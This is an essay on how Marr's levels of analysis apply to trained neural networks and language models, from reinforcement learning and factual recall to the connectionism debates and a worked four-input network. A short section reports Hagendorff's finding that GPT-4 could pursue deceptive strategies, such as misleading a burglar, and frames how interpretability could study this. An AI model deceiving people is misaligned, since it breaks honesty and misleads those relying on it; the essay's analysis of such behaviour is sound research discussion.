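At the algorithmic level they put Q-learning, a rule for improving estimates of Q. After each move, the rule shifts the old estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). Suppose the agent scores 1 point, γ is 0.9, and the best next action has an estimated value of 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so an old estimate of 4 goes up. Another rule, SARSA, uses the estimated value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that value is 3, the target is 3.7 and the old estimate goes down. The two rules are different algorithms for the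 same kind of problem, so they belong at Marr's middle level. The implementational level then covers the network's architecture, the optimiser that adjusts the weights, and the buffer of past moves that the program learns from.

All of this describes how a network learns. Davies and Khakzar point out that it has no bearing on what the trained network represents or which procedure it follows. They are right, because Q-learning, like gradient descent, is not the program the trained network runs.

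The omission matters for an argument that Hamrick and Mohamed try to clear up. The psychologist Gary Marcus had complained that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Hamrick and Mohamed find two complaints here. At the computational level, the program's goal is to score points, so anyone who wants it to understand objects should build that into the goal. At the implementational level, this kind of network may be a poor way to represent separate objects. But the most natural reading is that no internal state of the trained network tracks the ball, which researchers could test with a probe and an intervention. That is a question about how the trained network works, and their analysis has no place for it because it has already assigned the algorithmic level to Q-learning.

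Switching to the trained network does not automatically fill that level. Davies and Khakzar say that without some interpretation, a researcher can only call the activations "representations" and the forward pass (the run of calculations from input to output) "the algorithm", which they consider a trivial use of Marr. Saying more requires what they call semantic interpretation, which finds out what the activations represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which finds out what the network does with those representations. Using a probe to read off whether a word is a noun or a verb is semantic interpretation, and discovering a circuit is algorithmic interpretation.

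### When a component becomes the system

DQN processes images of the game with a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image and so can detect a pattern wherever it appears. When Hamrick and Mohamed analyse the whole agent, they place this network at the implementational level. They then analyse the network as a system in its own right. Its computational goal is to turn an image into a compact description of objects and scenes that stays the same when things move around. The convolutional design moves to the algorithmic level, as one of several possible designs for processing images. The implementational level now covers whether to run the network on one graphics chip or several, and what to do if its parameters do not fit into memory.

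The weights are the same numbers in both analyses, but the system is now smaller, its task is seeing instead of scoring points, and the bottom level is hardware instead of architecture.

Hamrick and Mohamed see this kind of zooming as a strength because it lets researchers compare what a component is good for with what the larger system needs from it. For instance, insensitivity to position is useful for naming an object but not for locating it, and a Breakout player has to locate the ball to get its paddle under it.

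Their other two examples assign the levels differently again. In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city once, a search procedure occupies the algorithmic level, and a neural network may supply its rules of thumb at the implementational level. In a hospital system that predicts which patients will get worse, the predictive model is algorithmic, and implementation includes data encryption and changes in how people behave once the system is in use. Across the four examples, "implementation" means roughly whatever remains to be decided after someone has chosen a method. This category is sensible for designers but much wider than Marr's physical parts.

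### Which task?

The computational level appeals to Ku and colleagues because people wrote the training objective of a language model and so already know it. The objective is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and knowing this helps Ku and colleagues anticipate where models make mistakes. Vilas and colleagues start instead from a single capacity, factual recall. They define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris), and factual recall as the task of completing a triple whose attribute is missing.

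When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it succeeds at both next-word prediction and factual recall. When people often write something false, it can succeed at the first and fail at the second. If most texts give Viking helmets horns, then "horns" may be an excellent prediction of the next word but a failure of factual recall. An analysis of the model as a next-word predictor then has to explain a success, while an analysis of it as a system that recalls facts has to explain an error, even though the weights and the output are the same.

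Ku and colleagues also compare models with another standard, the rules of probability, which require the probability of rain and the probability of no rain to add up to 1. GPT-4's answers systematically broke such rules, in much the same way as people's answers do. This is a fault by the standard of probability theory, but we might expect a program that learns to predict human writing to reproduce it. Next-token prediction is also only part of a modern chatbot's objective, because developers train it further on people's ratings of its answers.

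The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez has raised a related problem for minds, which Jurjako (2025) discusses in *How general are Marr's levels of analysis?*. Bermúdez thinks that Marr's levels suit modules, which are specialised systems with one well-defined job. He thinks general reasoning has no such job, so the computational level has nothing definite to describe. Jurjako replies that scientists already have useful computational models of some general abilities. For the mind as a whole, he turns to active inference, a theory that derives everything the mind does from one overall principle.

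Both of his replies have counterparts for language models. Vilas and colleagues analyse one ability at a time. The other approach treats next-token prediction as the single task of the whole system. This description is true of everything the model does during its first stage of training, but it explains little about any particular ability, because recalling a capital and finishing a joke both count as predicting text.

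### Units or chips?

Researchers who compare a network with a brain tend to put artificial neurons at the implementational level, where neuroscientists put real ones. In Ku and colleagues' version of Marr's bird example, aerodynamics belongs to the computational level, patterns of flapping and soaring to the algorithmic level, and muscles, bones and feathers to the implementational level. They explicitly put a network's artificial neurons and weighted connections at the same level as the muscles and feathers. Vilas and colleagues similarly call the network a "virtual substrate".

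If we compare a trained model with other computer programs, it is instead a procedure that processors and memory chips carry out. Keller and Eisenmann start from this view, saying that people understand the logic gates very well and that the matrix multiplications are equally well defined. But they then promise explanations of language models at the implementational and algorithmic levels, and none of the methods they review, which range from analysing neuron activations to tracing circuits, involves studying logic gates. They seem to change what they mean by "implementation" within about a page.

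There are good reasons for both usages. Interpretability researchers intervene on activations, not on transistors, and an artificial neuron has no fixed location on an ordinary chip. But some of a model's behaviour does depend on the chip. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so in a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Marr's rule that a bill comes to the same total however the shopper groups the goods therefore fails on real hardware. Chips that split up a long sum in different ways can produce slightly different outputs from the same weights and input.

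Marr's original scheme had room for both. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) distinguishes four levels: the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms to which the algorithm is committed, and the hardware that implements them. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) gives adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses as examples of components. Marr illustrates the scheme with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel, optical one.

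The four-level scheme separates the chips from the arithmetic they perform, which removes much of the conflict over the word "implementation". It also makes the comparison with the brain look less natural. Marr puts neurons at the bottom level with transistors, but an artificial neuron multiplies and adds, so it is closer to his adders and multipliers one level up.

### Deception

The three choices have practical consequences when people ask whether an AI system deceives. Keller and Eisenmann discuss an experiment in which Hagendorff found that GPT-4 and some other large models could carry out deceptive strategies, for example when a burglar asks where to find something expensive. For the trained network, the questions divide up fairly naturally:

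- At the computational level, in which situations does the model produce false statements that mislead someone, and what about its training or its surroundings makes this behaviour pay off?
- At the algorithmic level, does it represent both what is true and what the other person believes, and use the difference to choose its answer?
- At the implementational level, which units hold these representations, and does the deception stop when researchers disable them?

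The algorithmic question is hard to answer from behaviour alone. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and someone who has not looked inside should expect chocolate. In 2023 Ullman made the bag transparent and gave many examples in which GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, got the person's belief wrong. This suggests that the model follows a familiar plot and does not track what people know. But Keller and Eisenmann also cite Pi and colleagues, who found that many such errors disappeared once the story spelled out that people can see into transparent bags, so the model may have been able to represent beliefs but lacked that fact.

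Somebody who makes the other choices will ask different questions about the burglar. If the system is the learner, the main question is which examples and ratings made lying the better policy. If the task is next-token prediction, a lie to a burglar may be a correct prediction, because people in stories do lie to burglars, and there is no error that needs a special explanation. If the physical parts are chips, the implementational level contributes almost nothing. Two people could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the model is malfunctioning, because they have assigned it different tasks.

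### Finding the part is not finding the mechanism

Vilas and colleagues argue that researchers who find units whose removal stops the lying have not yet found a mechanism. Philosophers of science usually take a mechanism to consist of parts, what those parts do, and how they are organised to produce the result. Many interpretability studies supply only the parts. Researchers disable a component, or copy an activation from one run into another, and report that the behaviour changes. They may identify a neuron without saying what operation it performs, or map a circuit without breaking it down into steps.

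The recall of facts shows why this is risky. Experimenters had traced factual information in a GPT model to its middle MLP layers, the parts of a language model that have the form W₂ ReLU(W₁x). Hase and colleagues found that knowing where a fact is stored did not translate into successful editing, contrary to the prediction that those layers would be the right place to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the earlier work had misdescribed what the layers do, because nobody had set out the whole process step by step. They present this explanation as a conjecture, but the prediction failed whether or not they are right about the cause.

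Their own account of factual recall starts from the definition above and proposes an algorithm. The subject, the relation and the combination of the two each raise the scores of associated words. The model then combines the scores and picks the word with the highest total. With invented numbers, "France" might add 3 points each to "Paris", "Lyon" and "wine", while "capital" adds 2 points each to "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid". "Paris" has the highest total, 5, because it is the only word that gets points from both.

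Between this algorithm and the network's parts they insert a level of primitives, the basic operations from which the system builds its algorithms. Their candidate is a key-value memory. Each key detects a pattern in the input, and the value paired with it adds associated information to the output. An MLP layer can work as such a memory, because its formula (leaving out biases) is the same as

Σᵢ ReLU(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

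where the keys kᵢ are the rows of W₁ and the values vᵢ are the columns of W₂. The proposal therefore makes a prediction that could turn out false. Some rows of the first matrix should respond strongly to "France", and the matching columns of the second should raise the scores of words connected with it.

This extra level comes from the 1976 level of mechanisms, and Marr's examples included memories accessed by content, which is what a key-value memory is. But an engineer chooses adders and multipliers in advance, whereas Vilas and colleagues expect primitives to emerge during training. They warn against confusing these primitives with the neurons and activation functions that programmers build in, and they don't think the best division of a trained network into parts has to match the programmers' division.

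Vilas and colleagues find a precedent in neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits have a causal role in processing speech, but they understood what each circuit did much better once theorists had proposed the computational steps involved. In Zednik's terms, they had answered a where-question before a how-question. Knowing the location still helped, because it limited which steps were plausible. Vilas and colleagues accept that an explanation with gaps can be useful as long as people treat it as a sketch.

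### Does the disagreement discredit the levels?

Pillow, a neuroscientist at Princeton, revered the three levels as a student but now thinks neuroscience should drop them as its default framework. He argued against them in a debate hosted by the University of Cambridge. Máté Lengyel wrote the companion piece defending them, which Pillow urges newcomers to read with an open mind.

Pillow complains that nobody can say which of Marr's levels recurrent neural networks belong to. Neuroscientists often train these networks on a task and use them as models of the brain. Ritter and colleagues placed them at the computational level. Pillow doubts that Marr would have agreed, since Marr scorned programs presented as theories. Pillow thinks one could plausibly defend any of the three levels, depending on the framing, and that in his experience such debates make no progress.

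Pillow is right that a recurrent network has no level of its own, but researchers can use the same network to make claims at any of the three levels. Suppose someone trains a network on a task that monkeys perform in the laboratory. They might claim that the monkey's behaviour is close to the best possible, and use the network only to find out what the best possible behaviour is. They might claim that the network's activations go through the same steps as the monkey's brain. Or they might claim that its units correspond to cells with similar connections. Evidence against the last claim need not count against the first. The levels are a poor way to classify research methods, as Pillow says, but we can still use them to sort claims and the evidence that each one needs.

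People who use Marr's levels need to say which claim they are making. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* criticizes supporters of a popular theory that the brain reasons by the rules of probability. It accuses them of switching between Marr's levels to avoid committing to one claim, and concludes that the framework has become a "rhetorical escape hatch". Interpretability researchers could do the same if they report that disabling a component changes the output, call this a discovery of the model's algorithm, and retreat to the weaker claim when challenged.

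Hamrick and Mohamed expected readers to disagree with their placements and called this "a desired outcome", because applying the levels brings hidden assumptions into the open. This happened at least once, when Davies and Khakzar compared Hamrick and Mohamed's analysis with their own aims and saw that it concerned the learner. But it doesn't happen reliably. When Ku and colleagues cite Hamrick and Mohamed as an earlier application of the levels, they don't mention that the two papers mean different things by "algorithmic", so a reader of both could easily think they agree. Authors would expose more of their assumptions if they stated the system, the task and the physical parts before filling in the levels.

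### A level for learning

Pillow also objects that the number three is arbitrary, and cites schemes with two, four and seven levels. Marr's former collaborator Poggio (2012) agrees in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* that any attempt at a complete list is arbitrary. He then offers a longer list, which adds learning above computation and evolution above learning. His list has five lines, and the count of seven comes from splitting the bottom line, "Wetware, hardware, circuits and components", into three.

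Poggio made these additions because scientists' idea of understanding changes over time. Someone who knows how a machine can learn to recognise objects can build one that does, without knowing which algorithm it ends up using. Some researchers therefore regard an account of learning as a sufficient explanation, but Poggio thinks full understanding still requires every level. In May 2012 he thought deep networks were "likely to be just a distraction", but they turned out to be the machines that best fit his description.

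Two colleagues objected, and he printed their remarks at the end of the paper. Joel Leibo did not see how anyone could describe a complex system completely at the level of "learning", as one can at the level of its algorithms. He added that evolution looks like another learning algorithm. Keith Nishihara proposed giving learning its own three levels, in addition to the three levels for the ability that the brain has learned: the mathematics of learning, particular learning algorithms, and the brain mechanisms that carry them out.

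Nishihara's arrangement fits trained networks better than the ladder with more levels does. Q-learning and gradient descent go in the learner's column, and the steps the trained network follows go in a separate column for the network. Hamrick and Mohamed filled in the first column, and Davies and Khakzar want to fill in the second, so their accounts need not conflict. Vilas and colleagues warn that neither evolution nor the goals of biological learning translate easily to artificial systems.

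The success of learning also motivates the complaint that Marr favours the computational level. Pillow grants that starting from the computation has worked for easy problems. In 1948, for example, Jeffress worked out how delay lines could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had evidence of such circuits. Object recognition is harder because even specifying the computation is difficult. Marr's own proposals for vision failed in computer vision, while programs that learn from large sets of images succeeded. This is strong evidence about where research should start, but much weaker evidence about what an explanation should contain, because the people who built the successful programs are now asking what those programs compute and why it works.

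### Levels that depend on each other

The remaining objection is that Marr separated the levels too sharply. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying that, for anyone who believes "that the connection is the computation", Marr was simply wrong. A neural network's architecture and learning rule often determine what it can do, so a theorist cannot choose the computation first and leave the rest to engineers. Poggio had already called for renewed attention to the connections between levels, and *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* reports that he later questioned whether the levels can be separated at all.

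But dependence between levels can be useful. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological details help reveal which algorithm the brain uses. In an idealised network, many arrangements of neurons are equivalent. For example, rotating the activations of a purely linear layer and undoing the rotation in the next matrix leaves the output unchanged, so the responses of single neurons mean very little. Biological details break such symmetries. A cell cannot fire at a negative rate, which rules out most rotations. Once enough symmetries are broken, the responses of individual neurons become characteristic of particular algorithms. This argument uses the distinction between levels, because it treats facts about one level as evidence about another.

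Frameworks disagree about where the boundary between levels lies inside an artificial network. Davies and Khakzar, like Ku and colleagues, discuss dictionaries of directions in trained networks, not the chips that run them, but the two groups put those dictionaries at different levels. Part of the reason is that Ku and colleagues sort by method. They put inferences from behaviour at the algorithmic level, as in psychology, and recordings and interventions at the implementational level, as in neuroscience. But an experiment on the units can reveal a step in the algorithm, and an induction head is both a set of weights and a procedure for finding an earlier word. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the two levels.

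## What did the first dispute about neural networks and levels settle?

Psychologists and philosophers first argued about the line between algorithm and implementation in the 1980s, when researchers called connectionists began to offer small neural networks as theories of the mind. Their opponents held the classical view that thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in an ordinary computer program. Networks would be a rival account of thinking if they belonged at the algorithmic level, but at the implementational level they could show at most how a brain runs such a program, and psychologists could leave them to physiologists.

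### Broadbent against Rumelhart and McClelland

The argument began with a memory network that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1985. It kept all its memories in the same weights, so each experience changed many weights slightly and no single unit stood for any one memory. In one simulation, the network was trained on many distorted versions of a pattern that stood for a typical dog, and it came to respond strongly to the undistorted pattern, which it had never been shown. This can happen because the distortions cancel when the versions are added together. For example, if the typical dog is (1, 1, 1) and three distorted versions are (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), the three versions add up to (1, 1, 1). The network's learning rule was more complicated than addition but relied on the same effect.

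The established alternative was John Morton's logogen model of 1969, which gives every known word its own detector, a logogen, that collects evidence until it reaches a threshold. People recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently, which the model explains as a lasting change in the word's logogen. But the benefit depends on whether people hear or read the word, and even on its printed format, so the theory seemed to need several logogens per word. McClelland and Rumelhart expected almost any change in presentation to affect this benefit. Their network needed no extra detectors to account for the effect, because a slightly different stimulus produces a slightly different pattern of activation.

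The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied in *A question of levels* (1985). He accepted that memory is probably distributed in this way, but thought that psychological evidence was irrelevant to the question. He argued that distribution is a fact about implementation, while psychological theories belong at the computational level. A memory with a separate place for each item can compute anything that a distributed one can. He also defended logogens, arguing that one per word may be enough if the first presentation leaves its effects along the whole pathway to the detector.

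Rumelhart and McClelland (1985) replied in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level. Their example was sorting. Two methods of sorting a list compute the same function, but comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons, while repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists takes fewer than 10,000. Psychologists measure such differences when they record which problems take people longer and how performance declines under noise. Two theories of memory can therefore be equivalent at the computational level but still differ as psychological theories.

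Rumelhart and McClelland were right by Marr's definitions. Morton's logogens are a proposal about representations and processes, so if his model counts as psychology, a distributed model of the same task does too. That does not make the distributed model correct, and they admitted that experiments would not easily distinguish the two kinds of model.

Rumelhart and McClelland also thought Broadbent was partly right. Many of their colleagues compared the logogen model to a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the network to the same program after a compiler had translated it into assembly code, which is specific to a machine. On that view, there is little reason to work in assembly code, since Pascal is shorter and clearer. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two versions match exactly only because a compiler produced one from the other. Most possible assembly programs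 have no exact Pascal counterpart, and the brain has no compiler to guarantee one.

They preferred a comparison with physics, which they took from Paul Smolensky. Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory well for large objects but fails for small ones. Similarly, logogens might be useful approximations to patterns in a distributed memory. A logogen theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three, but a distributed memory can hold the equivalent of two and a half.

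This comparison shows that an exact higher-level description need not exist. A given network could still have one, because it could arrive at a program's exact steps without a compiler.

### "Mere implementation"

The next attack concerned the structure of thoughts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn counted a level as cognitive if the system's states at that level represent the world. They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine has a rule that applies to every expression of the form "P and Q" and writes down P. The rule depends on the fact that the expression "A and B" literally contains "A". The network has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". These nodes are only causally connected, and their labels are there for human readers, so the network would run exactly as before if the nodes were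 relabelled "rain" and "Tuesday".

The classical rule therefore also covers "C and D", whereas the network needs another connection, which it may lack. Human abilities seem to come in related groups. For example, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn took this as strong evidence for structured symbols.

They then argued that most of the advantages connectionists claimed for networks, such as speed and resistance to damage, concern implementation. Their example was the VAX, a computer of the time. Electrical activity in a VAX spreads through a network of elements that behave roughly like threshold units, but at the level of its programs the machine manipulates symbols one step at a time. Discovering that the brain is a network would therefore not settle whether the mind runs a classical program. Nor would calling networks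 implementation give them any special importance for psychology, because "'implements' is transitive", so quantum mechanics implements thought too.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that most existing networks had to count as theories of cognition, because their makers said what the nodes represented. In their view, the networks were wrong as theories of cognition but might be right as theories of implementation. People often sum up this charge as "mere implementation", which wrongly suggests that Fodor and Pylyshyn placed existing networks at the implementational level. They also counted the algorithm and its representations as the psychological part of a model, so they were closer to the connectionists on the point that divided Broadbent from Rumelhart and McClelland.

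### Between symbols and neurons

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, rejected the view that valid networks are "merely implementations" of symbolic programs. His article was in press when Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote theirs, and he was answering positions he had more often heard than read. He proposed a "subconceptual" level, where each unit stands for something finer than a concept and each concept is a pattern over many units. For example, in Rumelhart and McClelland's network for turning English verbs into their past tenses, "go" was a pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

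On this view, exact laws hold for the units, while descriptions in terms of words and rules are approximate. Smolensky's example was a child who says "went" correctly and later starts saying "goed". A classical explanation is that the child has learned the rule "add -ed" and applies it too widely. In the network model, the weights that produce "went" work well while the vocabulary is small and mostly irregular. As regular verbs arrive, the same weights have to produce many forms ending in "-ed", and "went" is lost until further training restores it. The rule roughly describes the network's behaviour at that stage, but the network doesn't contain it. Fodor and Pylyshyn sided with Alan Prince and Steven Pinker, who argued that the model fitted neither how children learn nor what adults know.

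Smolensky was equally firm that his networks were not models of neurons. They shared some general features with the cortex, such as states that vary continuously and knowledge stored in adjustable connections. But unlike neurons, their units had no location in space and exchanged only one type of signal. The networks seemed closer to the brain in how they processed information, but they were closer to symbolic theories in what their units represented, and modellers often borrowed the represented features from those theories.

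For Fodor and Pylyshyn, this middle level was still a level of representations, which connectionists merely "slice thinner". Classical theories of speech sounds and word meanings had long used features smaller than concepts, so using finer representations doesn't by itself separate the two sides. They disagree more sharply over whether a complete and exact account exists in terms of symbols. Smolensky accepted that if such an account existed, his research programme would have suffered "a genuine defeat". That made the question of levels partly empirical, though he thought a substantial test was probably at least a decade away.

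### Training first and explaining afterwards

In *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1990) argued that connectionism reverses Marr's order of research. Marr recommended starting with an account of the problem and using it to guide the search for an algorithm. Connectionists first train a network until it performs the task, then look for the higher-level account that explains its success. Clark was interested in competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem but leave open which algorithm carries it out.

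The standard example is NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the mid-1980s to pronounce English text. It received seven letters at a time and had to give the sound of the middle one. Training set the weights of its 80 hidden units, which sit between input and output, and the researchers did not specify what those units should represent.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg sorted the network's inputs by letter and sound, so that the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "city" fell into different groups. For each of 79 letter-sound pairs, they calculated the average activation of each of the 80 hidden units. A clustering procedure then joined the pairs with the most similar averages into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, until it had built a tree. The main division in the tree was between vowels and consonants. Vowels were grouped further mostly by letter, and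 consonants more by similarity of sound. They repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The networks' final weights were completely different, but the trees were nearly the same.

This is good evidence that some regularities in a trained network cannot be seen in a list of its weights. It is weaker evidence about the network's algorithm, because the tree shows which activations resemble each other but not whether later steps depend on that resemblance. NETtalk's output units also stood for features of pronunciation, so the correct outputs for vowels were already similar to one another.

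Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, raised a related doubt about Jeffrey Elman's networks. These networks learned to predict the next word, and their hidden activations formed clusters such as nouns and verbs. Drawing on work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater, Thornton suggested that such clusters may reflect the statistics of the training data. If analysing the text without a network produces the same clusters, finding them in a network reveals little about how that network works.

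Clark's reversal is also less complete than it sounds. NETtalk's designers had a pronouncing dictionary, so they knew before training which sounds the letters should produce. After training, they still had to work out how the network converted letters to sounds.

Clark also asked how the two accounts are related. On the "Newtonian" view, which he attributes to Smolensky, a classical competence theory describes an idealised part of what the network does, but the network does not embody or use that theory. On the "rogue" view, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory. A close match between rules and behaviour fits either view, so deciding between them requires evidence from inside the system.

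### Is a network that works a theory?

Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) questioned whether connectionists had offered theories at all. His main example was the reading model in Seidenberg and McClelland's *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming* (1989). They trained a network on about 2,900 short English words to turn spelling into sound, and it reproduced many patterns in how people read. For instance, people are slow to read "pint" aloud because it doesn't rhyme with "mint" and "hint", and the network's errors were larger for such words.

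McCloskey objected that a network can match people's behaviour without anyone being able to say what it has learned or how it uses that knowledge. Researchers have to work out a theory before they can program a conventional simulation, but with a network they can leave that work to the learning algorithm. If the network succeeds, it may be unclear whether it does so because of their ideas about reading or because of incidental choices, such as the number of hidden units. McCloskey concluded that networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories. He thought they could still help in developing theories, much as animals do in medical research, because investigators can examine and damage them in ways they cannot with people.

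Mark Seidenberg's reply, *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), distinguished two uses of networks. Researchers can use a network as a kind of statistical tool to implement a theory they already have, or they can draw on connectionism for a small set of general principles that apply to many abilities. As Goldsmith (1998) recounts, Seidenberg borrowed Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which capture the facts of one domain, and explanatory theories, which derive those facts from independently supported principles.

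The reading model shows what he had in mind. Each word a network learns changes weights that other words also use. Learning "mint" and "hint" therefore moves the weights towards the wrong vowel for "pint", which is too rare to counteract this much. "Have" is also irregular, next to "gave" and "save", but it is so common that the network learns it well. This explanation concerns learning and the statistics of English spelling, and one can follow it without reading the weights. It also predicts which other words will be hard.

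That is a substantial answer to the charge that connectionists have no theory, but much of McCloskey's point still holds. The principles explain why "pint" is hard for networks of this type, but not what steps this network takes when it processes the word. Someone must also show that the principles, rather than some incidental setting, produce the match with human readers.

### What each side conceded

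Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object in principle to networks as implementation, and allowed that networks might also account for some mental processes, probably statistical inference, though they doubted that much of thinking works that way. They also insisted that classical theories don't require explicit rules, since engineers can wire a program into a machine without storing it as text. Showing that a network follows a regularity without representing the rule therefore did not refute the classical view.

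Smolensky conceded more, writing that it was "far from clear" whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks, or whether they were a sound basis for modelling either human performance or neurons. He added that many existing research strategies in cognitive science would remain useful even if connectionism succeeded. Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that the choice between their model and Morton's would depend on how well each explained the facts of memory, not on general considerations about levels.

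By the early 1990s, little still supported Broadbent's original position. A network can be a proposal about algorithms, provided the modelers say what its states represent and which of its features matter. But nobody had shown in general whether trained networks have exact higher-level descriptions, or how to tell a description that the network uses from one that merely fits.

The question of whether networks are theories also persisted. Christopher Green's *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* returned to it later in the decade and argued that the answer depends on what the models are supposed to model. Goldsmith replied that others had already made many of the same points. In 2014 Rogers and McClelland reported that there was still vigorous discussion of the field's core questions, much of it growing out of work from the 1980s.

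## At which level is a matrix-by-matrix description of a network?

The connectionists and their critics argued about networks whose weights nobody could interpret. Even when a network is small enough to work out by hand, it isn't obvious which of Marr's levels its matrices belong to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a network, which solves a puzzle psychologists use to test abstract thinking. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, which they do if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. People and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons have not.

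### The network by hand

The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each input is 0 or 1. The first two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are one pair, and x₃ and x₄ are the other. The network applies three matrices in order, with ReLU after each:

y = ReLU(ReLU(ReLU(xW₁)W₂)W₃)

- W₁ has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1).
- W₂ has the rows (1, −1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 1).
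- W₃ is a single column, (1, 1, −0.99, −0.99).

The inputs here form a row to the left of the matrix, so each column of a matrix holds the weights that lead into one neuron. An output of 0 means "same relation", and anything above 0 means "different". Here are the calculations for one input of each kind:

| Step | Input (1, 0, 1, 1) | Input (1, 0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by W₁ | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, −1, 1) |
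| ReLU | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Multiply by W₂ | (1, −1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| ReLU | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Multiply by W₃ | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0 |
| Answer | Different | Same |

Both answers are correct. In (1, 0, 1, 1) only the second pair matches, and in (1, 0, 0, 1) neither does. If the minus signs in W₃ were plus signs, the second output would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contains a larger version of this network that subtracts the same two terms.

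A little algebra covers all the other inputs. Let p be the gap between the first two numbers, |x₁ − x₂|, and q the gap between the other two, |x₃ − x₄|. In the first hidden layer, each pair has two neurons. One of them holds the gap if the first number is larger, the other holds it if the second number is larger, and whichever is not needed stays at 0. The second hidden layer works out p − q, q − p, p and q, with negative results clipped to 0. The output is therefore

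y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q)

When each input is 0 or 1, each gap is also 0 or 1. If exactly one gap is 1, the output is 0.01, and otherwise it is 0. The network therefore gives the right answer for all sixteen possible inputs.

A much shorter description is that the network compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues draw this as a circuit of three identical gates that each output 1 when their two inputs match and 0 when they don't, and a formal test confirms that the circuit fits the network. The first two hidden neurons together act as the first gate, because they are equal (both 0) exactly when the first pair matches. Nothing in the short description corresponds to the second hidden layer.

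### An output that may or may not be an error

Geiger and colleagues' circuit takes only zeros and ones, but its matrices work for any numbers, so we can extend the example beyond the paper. For the input (1, 0, 200, 0), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "same". The gaps within the pairs are 1 and 200, and the output is 199 − 0.99 − 198 = 0.01, which means "different".

Anyone with the matrices could have predicted this exactly. If L is the larger gap and S the smaller, the formula for the output becomes

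y = ReLU(0.01L − 1.99S)

This is above 0 only when the larger gap is more than 199 times the smaller. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199, the network never makes a mistake. With decimals, it can make mistakes even when every input is between 0 and 1. For example, (1, 0, 0.004, 0) gives about 0.002, so the answer is again "different" although neither pair matches. Changing 0.99 to 0.999 only raises the limit from 199 to 1,999, and changing 0.99 to 1 makes every output 0.

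But nothing in the matrices makes the output for (1, 0, 200, 0) an error. It would be correct for someone who wanted to detect gaps of very different sizes. Geiger and colleagues discuss the general problem that whenever a simple description almost fits a network, a more complicated one that includes the exceptions fits it perfectly. Under the complicated description, the network never makes a mistake. To call an output a mistake, we have to prefer the simpler description even though it is less accurate. They suggest two possible reasons for doing so. The larger system that contains the network may treat the output as a mistake and tend to correct it, or simpler descriptions may in general be better for making predictions.

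McClamrock (1991) argues in *Marr's Three Levels* that an adding machine that fails only on astronomically large numbers is still an adding machine, but one that fails on everything above 7 probably isn't. Whether a description applies depends on how closely it matches the system's behaviour in its normal working conditions, and he doubts there is a general rule for how close is close enough. By this standard, the network compares pairs if its users give it small whole numbers, but it may not if they give it measurements with many decimal places. The matrices are the same in both cases, so we have to learn the working conditions from another source.

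### The case for the computational level

The matrices determine the input-output function f exactly, so anyone who has them can work out the correct output for all sixteen inputs. Stating what a system computes is half of Marr's computational level.

The other half of a computational-level description is why the computation suits the task. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that "take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess but hardly describes the computational problem of achieving it. The matrices, by contrast, give an exact mapping but no goal.

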